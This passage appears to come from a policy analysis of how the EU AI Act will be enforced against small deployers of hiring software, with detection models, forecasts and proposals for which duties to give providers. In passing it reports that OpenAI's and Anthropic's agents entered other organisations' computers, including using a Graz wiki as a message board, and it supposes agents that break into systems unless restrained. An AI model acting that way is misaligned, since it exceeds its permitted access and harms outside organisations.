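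The maker of a general chatbot can do less. It could program the chatbot to remind users who ask it to rank applicants that the law requires human review and notice. It could refuse such requests, but that would also turn away many people with harmless reasons for asking, such as a lecturer preparing a class exercise or a researcher testing for bias. It could ask users about their purpose, but it could not check their answers.

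Usage policies, the rules that customers accept when they sign up, cost almost nothing to write and may benefit the chatbot's maker more than job applicants. Article 25 exempts a maker from helping with high-risk uses that it has clearly ruled out, so a sentence that forbids using the chatbot for hiring decisions protects the maker even if no one at the haulage company reads it.

A small firm has more to fear from a closed account that would cut off its hiring software next week than from an expected fine of €900 a year. But most vendors reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send requests to it, so the model provider sees the vendor's account and not the vendor's customers. If 800 of a vendor's 2,000 customers ignore the rules, closing its account also punishes the 1,200 that follow them.

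No supplier can ensure real human oversight, because logs record that a manager opened the applications but not whether she thought about them. The model's maker knows even less, since the ranking leaves its servers before anyone acts on it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread over several companies and requiring one of them to pass on information does not unite it.

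The law does not require model providers to check whether their customers obey Article 26. The AI Office's questions about monitoring concern large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks. Cornelißen adds that the office's new powers create no duties for companies that build Claude or GPT into their own products. The office could press a developer to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, but it would struggle to find a legal basis for making the developer police customers' use of the model in job interviews.

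### Models that run on someone else's computer

All of these controls depend on the supplier running the model on its own servers or keeping an account for each customer. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and change it, so the developer has no logs to read or account to close.

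American companies already build on Chinese models with downloadable weights, which tend to be cheap and easy to adapt. Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, have both used them.

The AI Office can order a Chinese developer to withdraw a model, but it cannot retrieve the copies that companies have already downloaded.

A government could bar such models from public contracts or sensitive infrastructure, but that rule would apply to users. Officials would have to find out which contractors run the models, and regulating providers was supposed to make that kind of search unnecessary. Governments do at least have lists of public contractors, which they lack for Europe's employers.

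The haulage company is unlikely to download a model itself, because a firm of 40 people seldom has the equipment and skill to run one, but its vendor might well do so. Regulators could then no longer control the CV software through the model's developer, but a national authority could still order the vendor to correct it, whatever model it runs on. Small firms may also rent an open model from a cloud company. That company could close their accounts, but merely hosting a model does not make it subject to the Act's duties for model providers. Downloadable weights therefore weaken control by the AI Office more than control by the authorities that supervise vendors.

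### Private companies as enforcers

Relying on suppliers gives private companies work that public authorities normally do. If an authority orders the haulage company to stop using its software, it must give reasons, and the company can challenge the order in court. A supplier that closes an account is mainly applying its own contract, and a small customer may struggle to get an explanation. The supplier also earns money from the customers it is supposed to police, and if it is strict, it risks losing them to a lax competitor or to a model they can download.

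The companies' own conduct strengthens the objection. More than 30 of them had failed to publish a summary or answer questions about copyright, and both tasks are easier than supervising customers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not keep their own agents out of other organisations' computers. According to a report by The Next Web that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks that its agents were using a wiki in Graz as a message board before the company confirmed it in September.

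Monitoring also affects the privacy of third parties. To find out whether the haulage company uses a chatbot to rank applicants, the chatbot's maker would have to search conversations containing the CVs of 300 people who have never dealt with the maker.

These objections apply strongly to cutting off accounts but much less to defaults. A vendor can add a notice to every application form without punishing anyone or reading customers' data. If the law requires the notice, a public body has made the decision and the vendor only carries it out. Closing accounts is easier to justify in response to cyberattacks, where the requests themselves can reveal their purpose and waiting for an official could be dangerous.

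Customers who lose access by mistake would still need someone outside the company to hear their appeal. The AI Office could not hear appeals from across the EU with its current staff of 72.

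## What the cases share, where they differ, and a forecast of detection

The national authorities that will supervise users of hiring software have no list of the organisations they must check, whereas the AI Office does. Most of the regulators in the earlier cases lacked one too, so their results are the best guide to what the new authorities will find.

### Five points of comparison

| Case | Who starts a case | How visible the breach is | Organisations per official | Who judges whether the rules apply | What follows a finding |
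|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fines | Mostly complainants and tipsters | High for cameras and published documents, low for what happens inside a firm | About 7,500 | Rarely in doubt | Usually a letter or an order, sometimes a fine |
| Data protection sweeps | The authorities | Depends on honest answers | About 7,500 | Rarely in doubt | Mostly guidance |
| Product safety checks | Officials and customs officers | High once somebody has the product | No figures | Rarely in doubt | Removal from sale |
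| New York's hiring law | Complainants | Low, since a missing document proves nothing | No figures | The employer | Almost nothing so far |
| AI Act, hiring software | Not yet known | Low | About 1,400 in Germany | Mostly the vendor | An order or a fine |
| AI Office | The office | Companies are easy to find, faults in their models are not | Fewer than one | Rarely in doubt | Questions so far |

The figure of 7,500 organisations per employee is based on an assumed 4,000 staff at the 30 countries' data protection authorities and an assumed 30 million organisations. The German figure is the earlier estimate for hiring software.

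Most cases start with complaints or tips from outsiders, who report what they can see. Guests photograph cameras, and anonymous tipsters find unredacted contracts online. Job applicants in New York could see almost nothing, and they complained only twice in two years. Officials find far more problems when they choose whom to check, as the EU's product campaigns and the state's audit in New York showed. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that few organisations break a rule.

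Staff numbers alone do not explain how many fines each authority issues. Dividing each authority's number of fines for 2025 by its latest known or expected headcount gives about 132 fines per 100 employees in Spain, 107 in Italy, 46 in Germany, 28 in France, and between one and two in Ireland and the Netherlands.

New York's law differs from the other cases mainly because the employer judges whether the law applies. It is obvious whether a product is a toy, and the GDPR covers almost everyone who keeps a customer list. Under the AI Act, the vendor's stated purpose for its software and the date it first went on sale will usually determine whether the rules apply. But a firm whose employee ranks CVs with a general chatbot has to decide that for itself, as in New York, and an official with suspicions about the firm will have no product file to consult.

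### The countries that fine small organisations

The cases in Slovakia, Spain, Italy and Germany show that authorities can fine many small organisations. In Slovakia and Spain, much of the evidence comes with the complaint, and fines on small organisations are low enough that few people will challenge them in court.

Slovakia, with about 5.4 million inhabitants, issued 542 fines in 2025. If all 30 countries fined as often per head, they would issue about 45,000 a year, 21 times the actual number. That would still reach only one organisation in 660 each year, for breaches that are easy to prove.

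The AI Act's closest equivalent to Slovakia's contract register is the EU database in which public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use. A parent who suspects that software ranked her child's school application could check whether the school authority has registered it. Private deployers don't register, so a tipster can't check the haulage company this way. If Slovak-style enforcement comes to the AI Act, it will probably start with town halls and schools.

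### How many deployers there are

No statistics office counts the organisations that use high-risk AI, so the estimate must start from the number of firms. In 2024 the EU had 33.2 million firms with fewer than 50 workers, 251,000 with 50 to 249, and about 55,000 larger ones, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (2025).

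The EU's survey on AI covers firms with ten or more workers, and the number of such firms is harder to find. Eurostat's *Structural business statistics overview* (2025) reports that 99.1% of enterprises have fewer than ten workers, which would leave only about 300,000 with ten or more. A Eurostat news release (2025) from the same day gives 99% for firms with fewer than 50, so the overview's figure almost certainly combines two size groups.

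Employment gives a better estimate. The 33.2 million smaller firms employ about 80 million people. If firms with fewer than ten workers average 1.5 workers and firms with 10 to 49 average 20, then about 1.6 million firms have 10 to 49 workers. Adding the medium and large firms brings the total with ten or more workers to about 1.9 million.

About 380,000 of these firms, or one in five, used AI in 2025 (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). The share was 8.1% in 2023 (data.europa.eu, *Artificial intelligence in Europe*) and rose by 6.5 percentage points in the last year. At that pace it would reach almost 40% in 2028, slightly below Denmark's 42% in 2025. In transport and storage the share is generally below 12%, so the haulage company is ahead of most of its competitors.

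Most of these firms use AI to analyse text, write, or make images, and few of those uses are high-risk. The table shows two ways to estimate the number of deployers of high-risk systems from the number of AI users.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with ten or more workers | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Share that use AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those with a high-risk use | 8% | 25% |
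| Firms with ten or more workers and a high-risk use | 30,000 | 190,000 |
| Smaller firms with a high-risk use | Not counted | 63,000 |
| Schools, town halls and other public bodies | Not counted | 50,000 |
| Total, rounded | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The estimate of 63,000 smaller firms is based on the assumption that 10% of the 31.6 million smallest firms use AI and that 2% of those use it for something high-risk. The share of AI users with a high-risk use is the weakest number in the table, because the surveys don't measure it. INE, Spain's statistics office, has one category for firms that use AI to organise business administration (apparently about 20% of AI users) and another for business management (15%). Either could include hiring, among many other uses. Ireland's survey (CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*) puts automating workflows and assisting decisions in one category.

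The survey also has gaps where high-risk uses are common. In 2024 it did not cover finance, education, health or public administration, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Those sectors include credit scoring, insurance pricing and exam software.

The high case seems closer to the truth for 2028, because anyone with a chatbot account can rank CVs and the firm may not know that an employee has done so. The invented figure of 10,000 German firms with hiring software falls well between the two cases.

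### A worked model of detection

Suppose that AI authorities check 764 deployers every year, as many as answered the erasure sweep of 2025. With 300,000 deployers, the chance that they check a given firm is

764 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.25% a year

and about 2.5% over ten years. With 30,000 deployers it is about 2.5% a year and 23% over ten years.

The earlier estimate of 115 inspections a year for the German agency points to a similar number of checks. Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's population, so the same staffing per person in every member state would allow about 600 inspections a year across the EU.

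Small firms would be less likely than average to be checked if authorities chose firms as they did in the erasure sweep, where only about 78 answers came from firms with fewer than 50 workers. If nine-tenths of the 300,000 deployers are that small, authorities would check about one small deployer in 3,500 each year.

Officials also learn about breaches from complaints, from incident reports and from automated scans. Adding these to the earlier formula gives

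d ≈ v × (i + c + r) + s × w

where *d* is the yearly detection rate, and *i* (planned checks), *c* (complaints) and *v* (recognising a breach) are the same chances as before. The new terms are *r*, the chance that the firm files an incident report, *s*, the share of deployers whose websites an authority scans, and *w*, the share of breaches that a scan reveals.

The result depends heavily on the type of breach, so the model treats two types separately. Only people inside the firm can see a *hidden breach*, such as a manager's failure to look at the low-ranked CVs. A *visible breach* can be seen from outside the firm, such as an application form that doesn't mention the software. The table uses 300,000 deployers.

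| Source of the case | Hidden breach | Visible breach |
|---|---|---|
| 764 planned checks | 0.13% | 0.23% |
| Complaints | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| Incident reports | 0.025% | 0 |
| Scans | 0 | 3.0% |
| Found in a year | 0.18% | 3.5% |

In this model, officials recognise half of the hidden breaches they look into and nine-tenths of the visible ones. The complaint rate for hidden breaches is 0.05%, which would be New York's rate if its law covered 2,000 employers. The rate for visible breaches is 0.33%, the number of GDPR complaints a year divided by 30 million organisations. That rate is generous, because some of those complaints have no merit. The rate of incident reports is 0.05%, which applies Slovakia's rate of data breach notifications to the whole EU. Ireland's rate is 37 times higher, but multinationals file many of its reports. Scans cover 5% of deployers and reveal only 60% of the visible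 breaches among them, because some firms inform applicants by email.

The haulage company's expected fine is at most €320 a year, based on a 0.18% chance of detection and a maximum fine of €180,000, while compliance costs €7,200. With 30,000 deployers, the expected fine rises to about €2,400, which is still too low to persuade a firm that cares only about money to comply.

The next table changes one input at a time.

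| Change | Hidden breach | Visible breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 3.5% |
| 30,000 deployers, or ten times as many checks | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Ten times as many complaints | 0.40% | 6.2% |
| Ten times as many incident reports | 0.40% | 3.5% |
| Officials recognise every breach, and so do scans | 0.35% | 5.6% |
| Both recognise 6% of breaches, as New York's agency did at most | 0.02% | 0.3% |
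| Scans cover half of all deployers | 0.18% | 31% |
| No scans | 0.18% | 0.5% |

For visible breaches, detection depends most on the share of deployers that authorities scan. This is also what a small authority could change fastest, because scanning a website costs little. For hidden breaches, detection depends most on the number of checks per deployer, which an authority can raise only by hiring inspectors or finding a way to check many firms at once.

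New York's poor result in recognising breaches is a reason for caution about both columns. Officials who cannot tell a good audit from a bad one lose most of the benefit of extra checks. In the first few years, training them would probably help more than adding visits.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028 and 2030

The probabilities below are judgements. In the last two rows, "the year" means 2028 or 2030 itself, and a warning letter to the firm counts as finding a breach.

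| Forecast | 2028 | 2030 | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 member states have a market surveillance authority with the legal power to fine deployers | 50% | 90% | Up: infringement cases against late governments. Down: more bills that lapse at elections |
| Every one of these authorities has opened at least one case | 25% | 60% | National annual reports with case numbers |
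| Authorities in at least five countries check deployers in one joint campaign | 40% | 75% | A topic and date announced by the AI Board |
| An authority publishes an AI Act fine on a deployer with fewer than 50 workers | 50% | 85% | Up: a published fine on any deployer. Down: a second delay |
| The same, for poor human oversight or missing logs | 10% | 40% | A formal investigation of an employer |
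| Authorities find more than 1% of visible breaches in the year | 45% | 75% | A national scan of job adverts or public bodies |
| Authorities find more than 1% of hidden breaches in the year | 5% | 15% | Analysis of vendors' logs |

**Authorities.** At least ten countries had the necessary law by the end of July 2026, which left up to 17. Even if each of those 17 had a 96% chance of finishing by the end of 2028, the chance that all of them would is 0.96^17, or 50%. Some have a long way to go. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, Portugal had only announced its main authority, Romania had a government memorandum, and Poland had a bill that would create an entirely new body. Even Denmark, which had named its authorities in time, had a gap in supervision in August. Opening a case is an easy requirement to meet, but in some small countries nobody may complain for years.

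AI authorities could run their first joint campaign by 2028. Data protection authorities set up their scheme for joint sweeps 29 months after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the same interval after December 2027 would end in May 2030. AI authorities could move faster because product inspectors already run joint campaigns. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa reports that the AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and cooperation on market surveillance in September 2026. He compares that agenda to the operating plan of a regulator with a caseload. An agenda is weak evidence of cases, but this one makes a first campaign by 2028 plausible.

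**A fine on a small deployer.** Authorities can already enforce the bans and the rules for labelling AI-generated content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on the labelling rules, a tiny share of those that publish such content. Competitors tend to notice breaches such as an unlabelled deepfake in a shop's advert. A first small fine in Spain, Italy or Germany would not be surprising. The forecast is for a published fine, which lowers the probability, since the public probably hears about only one data protection fine in five.

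A fine over human oversight will take much longer, because the duty does not take effect for another year and older products are exempt. There is perhaps a 15% chance that lawmakers will postpone the duty again, since most of the technical standards are still missing. According to Marcelin, the standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management. An authority that finds a careless employer might prefer to fine it under the GDPR, as Hamburg's authority fined the finance company over its automated rejections.

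**Detection.** Both detection forecasts use a 1% threshold, but their probabilities differ because hidden breaches take more work to detect. With 300,000 deployers, passing the threshold for visible breaches would require scanning about 2,400 websites and writing to the offenders, on top of the ordinary checks and complaints. One ambitious national authority could do that alone. Passing it for hidden breaches would require about 5,700 proper checks a year, more than seven times the 764 in the model. The 15% probability for 2030 mostly reflects the chance that the true number of deployers is near 30,000 or that authorities find a way to examine many firms at once.

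Before anyone can score these last two forecasts, an authority will have to estimate from random checks how many deployers break the rules.

### The best case for optimism

The strongest reason to expect more detection is that authorities can use AI too. Market surveillance authorities can monitor remotely, according to the European Commission's description of their tasks. If an authority obtained logs from vendors that serve 70% of deployers, and a program recognised a fifth of the hidden breaches in them, a small team would find 14% of all hidden breaches in a year, about 80 times the 0.18% in the model.

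For that, authorities would need suitable logs from vendors whose products fall under the new rules, and a lawful way to handle applicants' data. Firms can also use AI to write convincing oversight records for reviews that never took place, which would lower *v* in ordinary inspections. If at least one authority published results from such an analysis by the end of 2028, a reasonable forecast would be a 40% chance of finding more than 1% of hidden breaches in 2030.

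The second argument is that one order to a vendor can replace thousands of inspections. It can, but it reduces the number of breaches without raising the detection rate. If vendors add a notice to their application forms, many offenders start to comply. The remaining offenders mostly use other vendors or a chatbot, and officials may find a smaller share of them than before. This is still a large improvement for applicants, though it would look like a failure if judged by the detection rate alone.

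How much vendors do voluntarily is less certain. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and the regulator can punish only what it has evidence for. In the model, the vendor meets the visible requirement exactly. It spends less on prevention when customers find it hard to switch vendors, because those customers gain little from monitoring and so produce less evidence.

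In Burnat and Davidson's example, the probability of harm is 60% without any prevention. It falls to 37% when switching vendors is hard and nobody audits the vendor independently, to 27% when switching is easy, and to zero when switching is easy and independent audits are strong. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the changes matters. That direction fits New York, where employers had to publish an audit but could keep using a biased tool. If a national authority ordered a hiring vendor to fix its tool, and tests then showed the fix at customers in several countries, that would be good evidence that vendors can bear most of the compliance burden.

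The third argument concerns inspectors who already visit ordinary firms. CMS counts 2,000 authorities, and if each asked five firms a year about AI, that would make 10,000 extra checks, 13 times the 764 in the model. If these generalists recognised one hidden breach in ten, detection would rise from 0.18% to about 0.5% a year. This would be a big gain for little money, though still below the 1% in the forecast. If there were only 30,000 deployers, detection would pass 4%.

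Most of those 2,000 offices never deal with hiring, however, and few labour inspectors, who would be better placed, have a role under the Act. If the labour inspectorates of several large countries added a question about software that ranks applicants to their ordinary inspection forms, and passed worrying answers to the AI authority, the 15% forecast for hidden breaches in 2030 should rise to about 25%.

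## What this means for safety obligations

If the forecast is roughly right, authorities will find about one in 30 visible breaches and one in 550 hidden breaches each year. A firm that cared only about money would ignore most duties at those odds. Real firms also respond to their software's defaults and to what other people can see, so they will comply with some duties much more than others.

### Duties sorted by who can see a breach

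| Duty | Who can see a breach | Do firms comply when inspections are rare? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must tell people that they are machines | Every user | Yes, because the supplier builds it in |
| Label deepfakes | Everyone who sees one | Large publishers yes, small firms often not |
| Tell applicants about hiring software | Applicants, if they know what to look for | Where the vendor's form does it, otherwise mostly not |
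| Tell staff and their representatives | Staff | Where staff have active representatives |
| Register high-risk systems (public bodies) | Anyone who searches the database | Yes, often late |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | The authority | On paper |
| Support staff's AI literacy | The authority, if it asks | On paper |
| Oversee the system | Colleagues | On paper, often not in practice |
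| Keep logs | The firm or its vendor | Where the vendor stores them |
| Monitor how the system performs | Hardly anyone outside the firm | Mostly not |
| Report serious incidents | Hardly anyone, until the harm becomes public | Mostly not |

These are judgements about small firms. A bank with a compliance department will do more of everything.

The difference at the top of the table comes from the supplier. A chatbot's maker writes the disclosure once for all its customers, but a shop that posts a deepfake has to remember to label it.

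Documentation duties have a different weakness. A bank that must send its impact assessment to an authority will write one, but the authority learns little from a document that repeats the law. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that tell companies which of the Act's duties apply to them. The researchers ran six invented cases, including CV-screening software, through eight of the tools and collected 48 reports. The reports often restated legal duties without saying who should do what, and the tools covered impact assessments poorly. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools may create a false sense of compliance. They did not study the firms that use the tools, but one tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so many firms probably start with a compliance checker.

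### Human oversight on paper

Suppose the haulage company buys new CV software in 2028. According to the European Commission's page, Article 26 requires a competent overseer but lets the firm decide how to organise its resources for the task. The manager takes a one-hour online course and saves the certificate. The owner signs a page appointing her as overseer, and the firm adopts a policy that a person reviews every rejection.

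In January, 300 people apply for an office job. Reading the 285 CVs below the top 15 would take more than 14 hours at three minutes each. The manager reads the top 15, selects the rest and clicks "confirm". The company now has a certificate, an appointment, a policy and 285 human confirmations, but nobody has read those 285 CVs. An inspector visiting in September would find the paperwork in order, and the firm may already have deleted the logs.

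If the logs still existed, the inspector could check how often the manager disagreed with the software. Suppose a careful reader would rescue 2% of the low-ranked applicants. She would then rescue about six of the 285, and the chance that she would rescue none is

0.98^285 ≈ 0.3%

Zero rescues would be strong evidence that nobody was reading. But a manager who knows about this test can rescue a few people at random, and if the software is very accurate, even a careful reader would find little to correct.

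### What public incident records can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of compliance in real failures. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with supervising a deployed system.

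Software then searched the reports and their metadata for keywords suggesting compliance with the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary American framework. The researchers classed each incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking evidence for each provision. They found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents to which the AI Act's reporting duty would apply. They classed 77.1% of all incidents as non-compliant with the Act's duty on providers to monitor products after sale.

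These figures are weak evidence of how many companies broke the law. A vendor's incident report to an authority normally stays in the authority's files, so a search of news stories will miss it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence can reflect a gap in the public record, but their summary still describes safeguards as "absent" in more than 90% of cases. They also leave comparing the automated coding with experts' judgements to future research.

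The dates are a bigger problem, because nearly all of these companies had no duty to report when the incident happened. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates the reporting duty for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and the rules that decide which hiring or credit systems count as high-risk start only in December 2027. The study therefore describes how companies behaved without a reporting duty.

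The study also reports that companies met the monitoring duty at least partly in 87.5% of the 24 incidents that internal monitoring detected, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Part of this gap comes from the method, which scored monitoring partly by how an incident came to light and so greatly favored companies that found their own faults.

Companies may find more than 5% of their faults even if they found only 5% of those on the public record. Suppose companies catch 900 of 1,000 faults and outsiders find the other 100. If the press reports five of the 900 and 95 of the 100, companies will have found 5% of the reported faults but 90% of all faults.

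In 57.5% of the study's incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or withdrew the system, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Publicity about a fault seems to make companies act even when no inspector is involved, which is a reason to value duties that leave evidence outsiders can find.

### Civil liability

Courts could do some of the work that inspectors can't. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Its preamble, which the legal site Lexaris reproduces, counts software as a product even when customers only rent it online, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because the directive also covers psychological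 harm and property damage of any amount.

Liability works well for AI that injures people. A patient hurt by a faulty medical device usually knows it and can sue without waiting for an official to inspect the manufacturer. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability for outcomes makes a vendor spend more on prevention no matter how weak detection is.

The product liability directive is a poor fit for hiring software. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the right to compensation belongs to natural persons, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. An applicant who loses a salary because software ranked her 200th would probably get nothing. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, so it does not cover a haulage company that misuses a sound one.

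A rejected applicant could sue the company under discrimination law, but only if she knew about the software. Suppose the software unfairly denies ten applicants a year an interview, and one in 200 such applicants finds out, sues and wins €10,000. The company's expected damages are then €500 a year, which is more than the expected fine of at most €320 but far less than the €7,200 that compliance costs.

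Countries must also pass laws to implement the directive, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found many of them moving slowly. Victims in those countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

The Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for their return in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak wants liability to cover testing and development too, which would matter for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. For small deployers, that argument holds only if member states carry out more inspections than any of them has planned.

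### Contracts, insurers and whistleblowers

A large customer can make its suppliers promise to follow the AI Act, but contracts more often pass risk to the weaker side. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent. A retailer that hires the haulage company also has no obvious reason to care how that company chooses its office staff.

Insurers have an interest in careful customers because they pay when something goes wrong. They could ask for logs before setting a premium, but there is little evidence that they do. Agent Liability EU's *100 Days to August 2* (2026), a guide on an anonymous website, says that general insurers are adding exclusions for AI while specialists develop new cover. An exclusion leaves the loss with the firm, so the insurer has no reason to check how the firm uses AI. Even an insurer that covered the risk would be unlikely to send someone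 to examine a customer with an expected loss of €500 a year. It would ask for the same certificate and written policy that satisfied the inspector.

Whistleblowers can see the hidden breaches, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act. In a firm of 40, though, perhaps three people know how the manager handles applications, so she could easily guess who had reported her. Mumtaz and colleagues name journalists, users, researchers and regulators among those who revealed the other 456 incidents. They do not mention employees, though some may have been the journalists' sources. Whistleblowing is likely to matter more at vendors and model developers, where more people know about a fault and one report can protect thousands of people.

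### Public buyers

Public procurement looks more promising because Article 26 of the Act already bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. They must also tell the vendor or distributor when they find one. A vendor that wants to sell to town halls therefore has to register its system, and the haulage company gets the same registered product.

Buyers can also demand more than the law does. In Burnat and Davidson's model, they set a minimum for how easily outsiders can check a system, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the vendor meets it exactly. If customers cannot switch vendors at all, the example's values give

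probability of harm = 0.6 − (1 − exp(−t))

where t is the minimum. A minimum of 0.2 leaves a 42% probability of harm, and a minimum of 0.4 lowers it to 27%. The numbers are invented, and the gain depends on a regulator that punishes what the evidence reveals. Demanding buyers would make inspections more productive, but they would not replace them.

### Incident reports from providers

Providers must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incidents happen. DLA Piper (2025) notes that deployers also have a role in identifying them. Information about a fault in hiring software may have to pass from the deployer to the vendor before it reaches the authority. If the haulage company notices one wrongful rejection in five, tells the vendor about one in five of those, and the vendor reports half of what it hears, the authority learns of 2% of the wrongful rejections. A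 vendor that tests its own rankings for bias could find the pattern without waiting for a customer to notice it.

Large developers sometimes report incidents. According to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. The break-in had a victim outside the company who could have made it public anyway, so it is weak evidence of what developers do when nobody else knows about an incident.

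### Whether unenforced rules do more harm than good

Rules change behaviour without fines when somebody reads them and can comply with little effort. A vendor's product team can add a notice to a form in an afternoon, and its largest customers will probably ask for one. In New York, one employer stopped using hiring tools for jobs in the city even though it was very unlikely to be penalised. Duties that regulators don't enforce can also matter in court. The Product Liability Directive lets judges presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, so a vendor that ignored the AI Act could lose a case it might otherwise have won.

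The objection that such rules put honest firms at a disadvantage is correct, but the disadvantage is small. Complying costs the haulage company €7,200 a year, and a competitor that ignores Article 26 saves almost all of that. The saving is about 0.1% of a €6 million turnover, so it will not decide which of the two firms survives.

The effect on which software firms choose may be more serious. Dedicated hiring software will cost more because it must come with documentation and logs, while a general chatbot costs a few euros a month. Suppose 7,000 firms use hiring software and the new costs drive 1,000 of them to chatbots. Applicants to the remaining 6,000 firms gain notices and logs, but applicants to the other 1,000 lose even the records that the old software kept. The obligations are still worth imposing at those numbers, but they would not be if most small firms switched to chatbots.

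On balance, the case for keeping unenforced rules is good when the duties take little effort or compliance is visible. It is weakest for paperwork about hidden conduct, where conscientious firms do the work and applicants gain little. If nobody checks oversight policies, an honest firm spends a day on one, while a dishonest firm produces one in ten minutes with a chatbot.

### Which duties to give to providers

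A duty belongs with the provider if the provider can perform it once for everybody. Storing logs, displaying the notice to applicants and testing rankings for bias are all duties of this kind. The law could require hiring software to do these things by default, instead of requiring thousands of employers to arrange them. The provider's duty to monitor its product would then rely less on information from customers. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans and asks only for a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This gives providers flexibility, but an authority that receives 200 plans in 200 formats will struggle to use software to compare them.

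A duty also belongs with the provider if one careless user can do great damage. When 90% of deployers tell applicants about their software, applicants get roughly 90% of the benefit. But if an AI agent can break into other organisations' computers unless its user restrains it, and 99% of 300,000 deployers are careful, any one of the other 3,000 could cause the harm. No realistic number of inspectors would prevent that, so the developer has to build in the safeguard before release and the AI Office has to check it. If users could remove the safeguard from downloadable weights, the decision to publish the weights also needs scrutiny.

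### Which duties need an outside trace

Where only the deployer can act, the rule should require it to produce something an outsider can check. Connecticut's requirement that the notice name the product is a good model.

Deployers that claim an exemption also need to leave a record of it, which New York's law does not require. The AI Act handles this better for vendors. If a vendor's product is meant for a use the Act lists as high-risk, but the vendor considers it too harmless to count, the vendor must still register it and document its reasons, which authorities can request. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

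Requiring vendors of high-risk systems to send authorities a yearly list of their business customers would help authorities more than either of these rules. Authorities can already demand such details in individual cases. A yearly list would give them the register of deployers they lack, without adding to the haulage company's workload. Vendors would object that customer lists are trade secrets, so authorities would need to keep them confidential. The lists would still miss firms that use a general chatbot.

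### Which duties need inspectors

Someone will always need to check whether human oversight is real. Inspectors could test it the way airports test baggage screeners, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans. The vendor of a hiring tool could add a few fake CVs from excellent applicants, rank them low, and record whether the manager overrides the ranking. Officials would then compare results across firms and visit those that did worst. The law would have to require this feature, since vendors don't want to sell software that exposes their customers' poor oversight.

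Regulators also need site visits or staff tips to detect emotion recognition at work and hiring by chatbot, because neither reliably leaves a trace outside the firm.

For the most serious uses, lawmakers can build an independent check into the procedure. Under Article 26, police who want to use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect must get authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a suspect from objective facts. Police must document each use in the case file and report on their use every year. This check would cost too much to apply to 300,000 deployers, but it does not depend on inspectors visiting police stations.
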